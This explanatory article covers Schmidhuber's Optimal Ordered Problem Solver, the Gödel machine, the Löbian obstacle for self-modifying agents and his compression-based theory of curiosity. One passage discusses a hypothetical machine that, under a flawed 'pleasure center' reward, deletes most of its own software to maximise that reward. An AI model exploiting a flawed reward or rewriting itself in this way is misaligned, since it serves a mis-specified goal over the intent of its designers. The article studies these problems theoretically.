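# Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and formal theory of curiosity at IDSIA

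## Background: program search at IDSIA and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist born in 1963, is best known for long short-term memory, a neural network design that dominated much of language processing in the 2010s. He has also pursued a more theoretical project to design programs that improve their own way of learning, with a mathematical guarantee that the improvement is real. This project produced the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. It also produced a formal theory of curiosity, in which an agent is rewarded for learning something new about its own observations.

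Much of the work comes from IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Lugano, Switzerland. The Italian philanthropist Angelo Dalle Molle founded it in 1988, according to USI, the Lugano university that now runs the institute jointly with a university of applied sciences. He wanted research free of university bureaucracy. The canton considered closing the institute in 1993 (USI, 2023). Schmidhuber became a director in 1995.

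In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) writes that a main drive of his research since his 1987 diploma thesis has been whether machines can learn better learning algorithms than those humans invent, limited only by computability and physics. His work on artificial curiosity followed in 1990, while he was still in Munich. At IDSIA he published the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) in 2002 and the Gödel machine in 2003.

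The insistence on a guarantee reflects Schmidhuber's view of how the field should advance. In the essay *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) prefers proving that an algorithm is optimal for a whole class of problems to building something that solves a hard problem by whatever means, because a theorem stays true, while next year's better heuristic may replace this year's. With OOPS, he tried to get both a theorem and a working program from the same idea.

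### Universal search

OOPS builds on a method now known as universal search, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. It suits problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, finding the factors of a large number may take a long time, but multiplying them to check the answer is quick. The method requires a programming language, a test that recognises a solution, and a probability for every program in the language. These probabilities are the search's bias, which might favour short programs or programs that follow certain grammatical rules.

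The search proceeds in rounds. Each round has a time limit T, and the searcher runs every program q for at most P(q) × T steps, where P(q) is the program's probability. If no program produces a solution, T doubles and a new round begins. Suppose a program with probability 1/8 needs 8 steps to produce an answer and have it checked. Its allowance is 2 steps when T is 16 and reaches 8 steps when T is 64. The probabilities add up to no more than 1, so a round takes at most T steps, and the whole search has by then used at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 steps. The method requires no advance knowledge of which program will work or how long it will run. A program stuck in an endless loop can use up only its own share of each round. Although every round starts again from the beginning, about half of the total time goes into the last one.

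Theorists usually judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, ignoring constant factors. Universal search is asymptotically optimal, meaning that no method does better by this standard. Suppose the best program p for some class of problems solves an instance of size k in f(k) steps. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) states that the search then needs on the order of f(k)/P(p) steps, where the factor 1/P(p) does not depend on k.

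The factor 1/P(p) can be enormous. If each additional bit of program length halves the probability, a program of 500 bits, about as much as 60 characters of text, has a constant of 2⁵⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber approvingly quotes Levin's remark that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite." Marcus Hutter, then a postdoc in Schmidhuber's group, had found a way to shrink the multiplying factor almost to 1 by also searching for proofs about how fast candidate programs run. But the proof search adds a fixed amount of running time, which may be enormous too. Schmidhuber concluded that both methods "may be viewed as academic exercises".

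### Bias-optimality

He therefore wanted a standard that keeps the constants in view. A searcher is n-bias-optimal if, for any total search time T, it is certain to solve every problem that has a solution p with running time

t(p) ≤ P(p) × T / n.

The running time includes the time needed to create the program and test its answer. When n is 1, the searcher is bias-optimal, and the worst-case search time grows in proportion to n.

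If a solution has probability one in a million and takes 100 steps, a perfectly bias-optimal searcher finds it within 100 million steps, and an 8-bias-optimal searcher within 800 million. Now suppose the searcher has stored an earlier program that solves most of the problem, so a short new program can call it. If this raises the probability of a solution to one in a thousand and the running time remains 100 steps, the 8-bias-optimal searcher's bound falls to 800,000 steps. The bound thus reflects the benefit of experience, whereas an asymptotic analysis would not show this thousandfold gain because it ignores constant factors.

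Bias-optimality does not depend on how good the probabilities are, so a search with a poor bias can be exactly as bias-optimal as one with a good bias, though it will take correspondingly longer. In the journal version, *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber (2004) describes bias-optimality as "a particular restricted notion of optimality" that may not suit every situation. The 2002 text opened with the bolder claim that OOPS is, "in a quite pragmatic sense", the fastest general way of solving one task after another.

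### How OOPS reuses earlier solutions

Universal search starts from scratch on every problem. In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried to fix this by raising the probability of any program that succeeded and lowering the probability of the others, at a rate chosen by hand. The method worked on some small learning problems but was not guaranteed to help, since a change that suited the first problem could slow the search on the second. OOPS instead keeps the initial bias and gives later programs access to earlier ones.

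When OOPS solves a task, it freezes the successful program, storing the code where later programs can read but not overwrite it. A later program can call the frozen code or run an edited copy of it. For the next task, OOPS divides its search time equally between programs that begin with the most recently frozen one and programs with any beginning. Both kinds can call frozen code.

If the aim is a single program that solves every task so far, the fresh search has to test its candidates on all of them, while the extension search needs to test only on the new task. The extension search can skip the old tasks because OOPS runs each program while writing it, and adds an instruction only when execution runs past the end of the existing code. The frozen program solves the old tasks without running past its end, so instructions added for the new task never run on the old ones.

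Because OOPS runs a program as it grows, the program's first instructions can also change the probabilities of those that may follow, and so change the search for the rest of the program. They might, for example, look up which instructions occur in an old solution and make those more likely. OOPS gives these first instructions a probability and a time allowance, as it does any other code, so it needs no separate machinery to search for better ways of searching.

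A real computer also has limited memory, and each of the billions of programs under test leaves changes in it. OOPS therefore searches the possible programs as a tree in which each branch adds one instruction. Whenever an instruction first alters a memory cell, OOPS saves the old value on a stack. When the program fails or runs longer than its probability multiplied by the current time limit, OOPS restores the saved values, backs up to the last instruction with an untried alternative, and tries that alternative. Undoing a program takes about as long as running it.

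Schmidhuber derives a worst-case slowdown by a factor of 8 relative to the ideal searcher with the same bias, including whatever the frozen programs have added to that bias. Splitting the time between extensions and fresh programs, doubling the time limit, and resetting memory each contribute a factor of at most two. The calculation leaves out hardware overheads such as measuring time and switching between tasks. With those included, he expected a factor below about 100 on the computers of the day.

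### Sixty tasks on a personal computer

For the experiment, Schmidhuber wrote a programming language with 73 instructions, modelled on FORTH, a compact language that keeps its data on stacks. The whole system was a dozen pages of C code and ran at one to two million elementary steps per second on a 1.5 GHz personal computer.

His target was the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which for 30 disks comes to 1,073,741,823. The solver gets no reward until the puzzle is finished. A solution that long is infeasible to find by searching through sequences of moves, but a short program that calls itself can generate all the moves.

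OOPS got no further than three disks in a week when it started directly on Hanoi. Schmidhuber then put thirty easier tasks before the Hanoi tasks, hoping to teach the system something about recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. In these easier tasks, the program was given a number k and had to write k 1s followed by k 2s. For each task in both series, a single program had to solve all sizes up to the current one.

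| Task | Total steps so far | Total time so far | What OOPS found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings, k = 1 | under 480,000 | under a second | a program for this case only |
| Strings, k = 2 | 10 million | about 10 seconds | an extension of the last program |
| Strings, k = 3 | 100 million | about a minute | a further extension |
| Strings, k = 4 | 2.85 billion | under an hour | a further extension |
| Strings, k = 5 | 3 billion | a few minutes later | a further extension |
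| Strings, k = 6 | 30.7 billion | 0.3 days | a fresh five-instruction program, correct for every k |
| Strings, k = 7 to 30 | about 20,000 more | 20 milliseconds more | the same program |
| Hanoi, 1 disk | a few hundred more | under a millisecond more | a single instruction |
| Hanoi, 2 disks | 260 billion | over a day | a fresh, rather odd program |
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 541 billion | about 3 days | a fresh ten-instruction program, correct for any number of disks |
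| Hanoi, 4 to 30 disks | 679 billion | about 4 days | the same program |

Over the four days, OOPS tested some 94 billion program prefixes. The count of sixty tasks slightly overstates the result, because 51 of them only required OOPS to rerun a program it already had. Some runs were still long, and the 30-disk case alone took 33 billion steps, about 5 per cent of the total.

The conference version, Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, presents OOPS as the first general system to learn a solver for any number of disks. One earlier learning system had managed three disks and another five, and conventional planning programs tended to fail beyond 15. Those planners searched among possible moves, whose number grows rapidly as disks are added, while OOPS searched for a program, which could be the same length regardless of the number of disks.

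The ten-instruction solver shows how the earlier training helped. Its first three instructions put the number 3 on the stack, subtract 1, and use the resulting 2 as the index of the frozen recursive program from the string tasks. This makes every instruction in that program more probable, including those that open a recursive procedure, make it call itself, and close it. The other seven instructions build the Hanoi procedure, which calls itself, moves a disk, and calls itself again, swapping the roles of the pegs.

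With this preparation, the complete solver had a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the seven-instruction core without the preparation. The ratio is about 2,000, which Schmidhuber reports as a speed-up of "a factor of 1000 or so", or a few days of search instead of several years. He calculated this factor from the probabilities. The only direct comparison is the week-long search without the string tasks, which failed.

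### How much the designer supplied

OOPS found the solver in a language that Schmidhuber had prepared for the purpose, and he acknowledges this and lists the sources of bias. The language had one instruction for moving a disk and two for exchanging the roles of pegs, and the program received the number of disks as an input. The instruction that opened a recursive procedure already included the test for zero and the countdown by one, and another instruction inserted the recursive call. OOPS had to discover how to combine these parts, which is a real achievement for blind search, but it did not have to invent recursion.

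Schmidhuber also raised the probabilities of six instructions by hand before the Hanoi tasks began. Three of these instructions produce the numbers of the Hanoi operations, and one makes the contents of an old program more likely. The transfer from strings to disks depended on these adjustments. Without any adjustments, each instruction starts at 1/73, and the same arithmetic gives the ten-instruction solver a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Its seven-instruction core alone would have had a probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, so reusing the old program would have made this solution harder to find.

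A different choice of language would have helped even more than the training. Schmidhuber notes that if he had kept only the instructions the core uses, the core's probability would have been 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 13,000 times higher than what OOPS achieved by learning. OOPS could then have solved the 10-disk problem in under an hour without first solving easier tasks. But choosing those instructions requires knowing the answer, and the resulting language can no longer express every program. The experiment achieves Schmidhuber's stated purpose of illustrating how the method works, but one successful transfer in a prepared setting is weak evidence that a system will benefit from experience across tasks nobody has arranged for it.

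The order of the tasks was his choice too. OOPS gains only where one solution contains information about the next, and two arbitrary problems generally share none. Schmidhuber replies that people rarely pose arbitrary problems. Teachers arrange exercises in sequence, and an engineer improving a design returns to nearly the same problem each time. This is fair, but it leaves the teacher with much of the work. A badly chosen sequence can cost more time than going straight for the final task, and given only a single hard task, OOPS does not break it into easier ones and freeze their solutions. (PowerPlay, a later system from 2011, invents its own tasks.)

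### Limits of the method

A growing store of frozen programs provides more code to reuse, but it also makes useful pieces harder to locate and address. Schmidhuber expected much of the later code to deal with finding and using the earlier code.

The search time for new code still grows exponentially with the code's length. Schmidhuber illustrates this with a computer of the sun's mass, working at the physical limits of computation. Within a minute, it might find a solution that needs 200 bits of new code and 10²⁰ steps of running time, but it would fail for centuries to find one that needs 300 bits. Faster hardware therefore lets OOPS find only slightly longer pieces of new code, a few bits at a time. Larger gains have to come from a better bias or from earlier solutions that make the next one easier to find.

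OOPS also needs an environment that it can reset. In a simulation, it can return a robot arm to its starting position after each failed program. It may not be able to do this exactly with a physical arm, in which case part of the theory no longer applies.

The difficulty is worse for an agent with a single life. If its aim is to collect as much reward as possible over that lifetime, it can measure a program's value only by running it for the whole lifetime. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that a universal search could therefore test exactly one candidate, so the agent has to predict instead. He gives the example of an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box holds 100n Swiss francs and the right box holds 2ⁿ. The left box pays more for the first nine trials, and a searcher that looks for whatever has worked best so far will stay with it.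 In the tenth trial, the right box holds 1,024 francs and the left 1,000, and only an agent that has worked out the pattern will switch in time.

Schmidhuber sketched a way around this with two copies of OOPS, one searching for programs that predict the environment and the other for actions that score well under the best predictor so far. In 2002 he left open whether this was provably a near-optimal use of limited time, and by 2004 he conceded that it was not necessarily the best way. The Gödel machine, his proposal for the single-life case, can still use OOPS to search for proofs, since a computer can check a proof quickly and discard a failed attempt without affecting the outside world.

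## The Gödel machine: what is proved and what the proof assumes

A Gödel machine runs once, for T time steps, and cannot repeat any part of the run. Its initial software has two parts, which share the processor. The initial problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the software together with a proof that switching to it is beneficial. Once it finds both, the machine switches to the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or all of the software. Schmidhuber named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a mathematical statement that asserts its own unprovability.

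### The design

The machine can prove things about its own future only if it has a formal description of whatever affects that future. The designer supplies this description as axioms, which form part of the initial software. Schmidhuber divides them into six groups.

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | how each step changes the memory | the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps |
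| Reward | what counts as a reward or a cost | total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | what the designer knows about how the world reacts | the world follows some computable probability distribution |
| Uncertainty and strings | ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of bit strings | the rules for calculating an expected value |
| Initial state | the memory at the first step, including the software | bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
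| Utility | the goal | the expected sum of future rewards |

The proof searcher runs a universal search over small programs that write proofs, rather than listing proofs in order of length, because a short program can produce a very long proof. These programs have only six instructions for working on a proof. They can fetch an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete a line to free memory, propose a rewrite, record an observation, or call for a check. Any line these instructions add must follow from the axioms or from what the machine has observed, so the finished proof needs no separate verification.

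The instruction that records observations lets the machine use experience in its proofs. It reads a stretch of memory, which may hold inputs from the world, and adds a theorem stating which bits were there at a given time. Reading takes time, so in Schmidhuber's example a reading that begins at step 7,770,000 yields a theorem about step 7,775,555. If reading would change the bits in question, the instruction does nothing.

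The check compares the last line of the proof with a fixed form, the target theorem, which concerns a switch at a time t₁ in the near future. If the line matches and enough time remains before t₁, the instruction changes a switch bit from 0 to 1. It then waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can overwrite everything except what is reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

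### How a program can contain its own description

The initial-state axioms describe the very software that contains them. This looks circular, since a full copy of the code inside the code would need another copy inside it, and so on. But the software needs only a method for reconstructing its own text, and even an English sentence can provide one:

Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

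Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted phrase will write out the entire line. The phrase appears once as an instruction and once as text to copy, so it never has to contain itself.

A program that prints its own source code works in the same way. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains this using Kleene's second recursion theorem, from the 1930s. For any computable way of transforming programs, the theorem guarantees a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If the transformation turns each program into one that prints the original's source code, the theorem gives a program that prints its own. If the transformation turns each program into one that simulates the original for a limited number of steps, the theorem gives a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps.

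### The utility function and the target theorem

Schmidhuber's usual utility function is the reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ [ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here s is the content of the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, t is the current step and r(t) is the reward at that step. E_μ is the expected value under a probability distribution μ, which describes how the environment behaves. The machine may not know μ exactly, but the axioms restrict μ to a set of candidates. Searching for proofs uses steps from the same lifetime in which the machine collects reward, so the function automatically accounts for the time spent searching. A designer can choose a different function, such as one that favors the best worst-case outcome.

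The target theorem compares two futures that differ only in the switch bit:

u[s(t₁) with switch bit 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switch bit 0, Env(t₁)].

In words, switching to the proposed rewrite at t₁ yields more expected reward than keeping the current software and continuing to search. The machine does not have to calculate either value if it can prove which is larger. Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine switches once it has proved that doing so will not lower expected reward.

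The Global Optimality Theorem applies to any rewrite that the machine carries out after proving a target theorem. If the axioms are consistent, starting this rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later. The proof uses the fact that the search continues while the switch bit is 0, so the right-hand side of the target theorem's inequality already includes the value of every rewrite the search might still find. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false and the machine could not have proved it.

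Suppose a proposed rewrite is worth 60 units of expected reward. If continuing the search is worth 55 and the machine proves that the rewrite is worth more, it carries out the rewrite. If continuing is worth 70, perhaps because the search will probably find something much better soon, the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching. It also keeps searching if continuing is worth 55 but it finds no proof that the rewrite is worth more.

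The guarantee requires the designer's axioms about the hardware and the environment to be true as well as consistent, because consistent axioms can still describe the world wrongly. A machine with such axioms might prove that switching is worth 60 and continuing 55, when continuing is really worth 70.

The rewrite is "optimal" only compared with what this particular searcher would go on to produce. A program worth 1,000 may exist, but it adds nothing to the value of waiting if the searcher would not reach it before the machine's life ends. A slower initial searcher can make the standard easier to meet, because it lowers the value of waiting. Schmidhuber describes the optimality as relative to the initial proof searcher the designer chooses.

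The comparison does include the distant consequences of a rewrite. The new software may rewrite itself again, and the target theorem includes the rewards and losses that follow from those later changes. Schmidhuber therefore sees no need for a separate level that learns how to learn, or for another level above that.

Some rewrites should be much easier to justify than others. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to plan the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying, and settle the details later. At the other extreme, a machine with a lifetime of a hundred years might prove that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware.

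### Comparison with Hutter's methods

HSEARCH, Hutter's proof-based refinement of universal search, takes a well-defined problem and looks for programs that provably solve it within some time limit. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running the program with the best proven time limit so far.

AIXI(t,l) extends the approach to an agent that acts in an unknown world. It derives from AIXI, a mathematical ideal that weighs all computable environments and needs unlimited computing power. Before it starts to act, AIXI(t,l) examines every proof up to length L and keeps the programs of at most l bits and t steps per cycle that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. In each cycle it runs all these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. The preparation takes on the order of L × 2ᴸ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of t × 2ˡ. With l at 100 bits, that could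 mean running about 10³⁰ programs before every action.

The proof searchers in both methods are fixed, so these costs never fall. HSEARCH also has to prove that a program is correct for every possible input, even if the user cares about only one. A Gödel machine needs to prove only what matters for its utility function, and it may speed up its own proof searcher. It can start with AIXI(t,l) as its problem solver and later replace it. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which repeatedly pressing a lever brings the maximum reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon AIXI(t,l)'s long preparation and start pressing the lever.

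This advantage begins only with the first useful rewrite. Until then, the Gödel machine runs a universal search that has a large constant factor of its own. The theorem does not guarantee that a rewrite will happen within the machine's lifetime.

### What happens to the goal

The utility function is part of the software, so a rewrite may replace it too. The machine evaluates such a rewrite with its current utility function. Schmidhuber (2009) points out in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* that the machine therefore cannot adopt a "bogus" function that assigns huge rewards for nothing, because those rewards have no value under the current function. A change could pass if, for example, the new function took less time to compute and led to the same actions.

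The proof requirement protects the utility function, including any mistakes in it. One of Schmidhuber's examples of a possible rewrite involves a task that rewards the machine for stimulating a "pleasure center" as often as it can. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to save time. Schmidhuber calls such environments uninteresting, but a utility function that had this flaw by accident would lead to the same result, and the machine would first prove that the deletion was the right choice under that function.

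### The limits Schmidhuber states

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If the statement that a change would be an improvement is one of these, a Gödel machine cannot make the change, even with unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, it also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Schmidhuber rejects the extreme reading, on which a machine could prove only trivial improvements, because the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a machine with a limited life faces a limited number of events. Mathematicians also regularly prove useful things about particular programs. These points answer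 the extreme reading but leave open how many useful rewrites have findable proofs.

Recent work also distinguishes having a good program from knowing that it is good. Zhang and colleagues prove that whether a self-modification is an improvement is undecidable in general. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a small example of how tests can mislead. A learner asks a teacher to classify the numbers 3, 5 and 6, in binary 011, 101 and 110. The answers are no, yes and yes. They fit both the rule "exactly one of the last two digits is 1" and the rule "the first digit is 1", but the two rules give different answers for 001. To know when it has asked enough, the learner needs information about which rules are possible, and Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this information from arbitrary programs. Lu adds that the result does not limit practical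 improvement.

Schmidhuber's broader reply is that people face the same limits. If no proof of a rewrite's value exists, he writes, "humans cannot do much either". People do face the same limits on what they can prove, but engineers constantly adopt changes that they have tested without proving that the changes are improvements. In the 1990s Schmidhuber himself built learners that kept a change to their own code only if experience showed that it sped up reward. A Gödel machine can use test results as evidence in a proof, but it cannot act on them without a proof.

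### The Löbian obstacle

A more specific doubt came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They found a difficulty now known as the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) applied it to the Gödel machine in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

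They begin with a simplified agent that has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in a formal theory T, that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. Its designers have a simple reason to trust it. The agent takes either the default or something that T proves to be no worse, and the designers believe that what T proves is true. Now suppose the agent considers a rewrite that would leave behind a successor of the same design, also using T. It tries to repeat its designers' argument:

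1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor will take either its own default action or an action that T proves to be no worse.
2. To conclude that the action really is no worse, the agent needs the principle "if T proves a statement, the statement is true".
3. Applied to the statement "0 = 1", this principle implies that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.
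4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, goes further. T can prove "if T proves this statement, it is true" only for statements that T already proves outright.

So the agent cannot complete the argument, even though its designers found it convincing. Adding the principle to T would make T inconsistent, and T could then prove every statement, including that the default is the worst possible choice.

A Gödel machine meets this difficulty whenever a rewrite would leave it relying on further proofs from the same axioms. One of Schmidhuber's examples of an easy target theorem concerns a rewrite that makes part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But finding rewrites faster helps only if the rewrites are good, and to show that they are, the machine would have to rely on its own future proofs.

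The target theorem creates a further problem. The machine's default is to keep searching without rewriting itself, so to prove that a rewrite is strictly better, it must prove that continuing to search would be worse. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so if the machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, it cannot rule out that by continuing it would accept a faulty proof for a program that happens to be the best possible. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine will therefore be unable to prove that any action is strictly better than continuing to search.

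Schmidhuber's lever example seems to avoid this problem, but only because the rewrite earns the highest possible reward. No program can earn more than one that presses the lever at every step, and continuing with the preparation would certainly miss some presses, so the proof holds whatever the searcher might accept later. For most problems worth solving, a rewrite improves on the present software without reaching a maximum.

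A known, finite lifetime also weakens the logical barrier. In a predictable world, the machine's whole future is then a finite calculation, and a proof could follow it step by step without assuming that the axioms are consistent. Such a proof would generally take at least as long as the lifetime it describes, so the machine would still need a shorter one.

### Too much trust

An agent that trusts its successors too readily runs into a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now or do nothing and leave the same software with the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the goal is met, so the agent concludes that it can wait. Every later version reasons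 the same way, so the button is never pressed.

An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot justify trusting its later self, so it presses the button and avoids this trap. Fallenstein and Soares observe that the Löbian obstacle prevents the agent from failing in this case, so any solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The simplest partial solution uses a chain of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory consists of the previous one plus the principle that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. A longer chain allows more rewrites, but each successor still uses a weaker theory than its parent.

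In 2013 Fallenstein found a more promising arrangement, an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory can prove that the next one's theorems are true if they have a certain form, such as "up to any given step, the AI has not destroyed the world", where a computer can check each step. The theory's number goes up with each rewrite instead of down, so the agent never runs out of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of expected rewards can take this form if later rewards count for progressively less. They still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem. They also could not extend their positive results to the Gödel machine, where the default action itself depends on the proof system.

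The objection raises doubt about whether the machine can prove target theorems for the most important rewrites, those that leave it able to keep improving itself. It does not refute the Global Optimality Theorem, which applies only after the machine has proved a target theorem.

### Ways around the obstacle

A commenter on *AI reflection problem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes giving up full self-modification. In this design, a program O acts in the world and a fixed program M searches for proofs. When M proves that another program would achieve higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with that program and keeps searching. M compares the new program only with O, so it does not have to prove anything about its own future proofs. The commenter argues that little is lost, since M can install a program that modifies itself.

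The design has drawbacks, however. M can never become faster, which is the fault Schmidhuber found in HSEARCH. It also accepts any improvement on O, even if waiting for a better one would yield more utility, and some of O's actions in the meantime may be irreversible. And if the new program relies on proofs in M's own theory, M must again establish that those proofs are trustworthy.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a program examine itself by simulation, running a copy of its own code for a limited time and evaluating the result. They prove that a version of this construction is equivalent to the Gödel machine, so the optimality guarantee also applies to it. But to get that guarantee, they make the evaluation and rewriting steps match the Gödel machine's, so this version again needs a target theorem.

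Another possibility is to replace certainty with probability. Schmidhuber had already suggested that a realistic Gödel machine would treat theorems as probable, because physical hardware makes errors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason in probabilities. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle was subject to the procrastination paradox instead.

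Demski and colleagues sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges its actions as parts of a plan chosen in advance. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated follow-up, their theorem shows that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem concerns stability, while the Gödel machine is meant to find improvements. The theorem also assumes logical omniscience, which means that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs from the start. Such an agent would have no use for a proof searcher. The follow-up includes an attempt to weaken this assumption.

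## Curiosity as compression progress: the formal theory and its experiments

External rewards are rare in many environments. OOPS received no reward until it had finished a puzzle, and a Gödel machine whose utility function counts only external rewards may go a long time without any. Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity adds an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself. The agent records everything it observes and earns this reward whenever it learns to compress the record into fewer bits.

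### The formula for intrinsic reward

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) builds the agent from a history, a compressor and a controller. The history contains every action, observation and reward. The compressor keeps searching it for regularities that let it store the data in less space. The controller chooses actions and learns by trial and error to prefer those that bring reward. In principle, a Gödel machine could serve as the controller, with expected intrinsic reward as its utility function.

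A program that predicts observations can also compress them. If most of its predictions are right, the agent needs to store only the program and the corrections for its mistakes. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short formula that replaces much of the recorded data on falling apples and other objects. Storing the whole history may also be feasible. Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the data rate of a film.

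When the compressor changes between step t and step t + 1, the simplest form of the intrinsic reward is

r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Here h(≤t+1) is the history up to step t + 1, p(t) is the old compressor and p(t+1) is the new one. C is the number of bits needed to encode the history with a given compressor, including the length of the compressor. If C left out that length, a compressor could contain a copy of the data and appear to compress it perfectly.

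Both compressors have to encode the same history. Suppose the history takes 1,000 bits, the latest observation adds 200, and learning then brings the total down to 900. The old compressor needs 1,200 bits for the extended history and the new one needs 900, so the reward is 300. Subtracting 900 from the earlier total of 1,000 would give only 100, because the 200 bits added by the new observation would offset most of the reduction from learning.

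Now take three streams of data, each 1,000 bits long in raw form.

| Stream | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A pattern the agent already knows | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A newly found regularity | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

The agent receives the reward of 600 only once. If it observes the same regularity again and learns nothing more about it, the two compressors perform equally well and the reward is zero.

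Schmidhuber's agent has a reason to leave a dark room, because it soon runs out of things to learn there and stops getting curiosity rewards. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, contrasts this with the theory of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose agents act to make their observations more predictable. Critics of Friston's theory object that such an agent ought to find a dark room and stay there.

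To earn reward, the controller has to anticipate where progress is possible. In Schmidhuber's example, an environment contains red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The controller can learn to open the next red box even though it has never seen what is inside.

### From prediction error to learning progress

Schmidhuber's first curious agent, from 1990, used a simpler reward. One neural network predicted the next inputs, and a second network chose the actions and was rewarded in proportion to the first network's errors. This design relied on the predictor improving wherever it did badly. The predictor cannot improve on a noisy screen, so its error stays high and the agent keeps earning reward for watching. The same problem arises when a real pattern is too difficult for the predictor to learn.

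In 1991 Schmidhuber therefore began to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions. In one version, a separate network estimated how reliable the predictions were, and the agent earned reward when this reliability rose. In another, a network learned to forecast how much the predictor would change in response to an input. Noise changes the predictor slightly in one direction and then another, and these changes cancel out, so the network can learn to expect no net change from noise. In a simple artificial world, directed exploration had advantages over random exploration.

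Jan Storck, Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber extended the idea in 1995 to worlds where the same action can have different results. Their agent kept a probability for each possible result, and its reward was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its probabilities before and after an observation, which measures in bits how far the observation shifted its beliefs. An agent that goes from giving two results equal chances to giving one of them a 90 per cent chance gains about 0.53 bits. After an agent has watched a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the next toss hardly changes its estimate, so the reward is close to zero even though the toss is just as unpredictable as before.

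These agents also explored better than random ones, but they could find only statistical regularities. The digits of π look random to a learner that counts how often each digit follows another, yet a short program computes all of them. An agent that studied π with the 1995 method would get almost no further reward once it had learned that all digits are equally common.

### Two modules that bet against each other

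Between 1997 and 2002, Schmidhuber built a system to look for regularities of this deeper kind. Its two learning modules, which he called the left brain and the right brain, wrote programs. Either module could propose running a program as an experiment and bet on the outcome. The other could refuse the bet or accept it by making the opposite prediction. The system then ran the program and transferred the stake from the loser to the winner.

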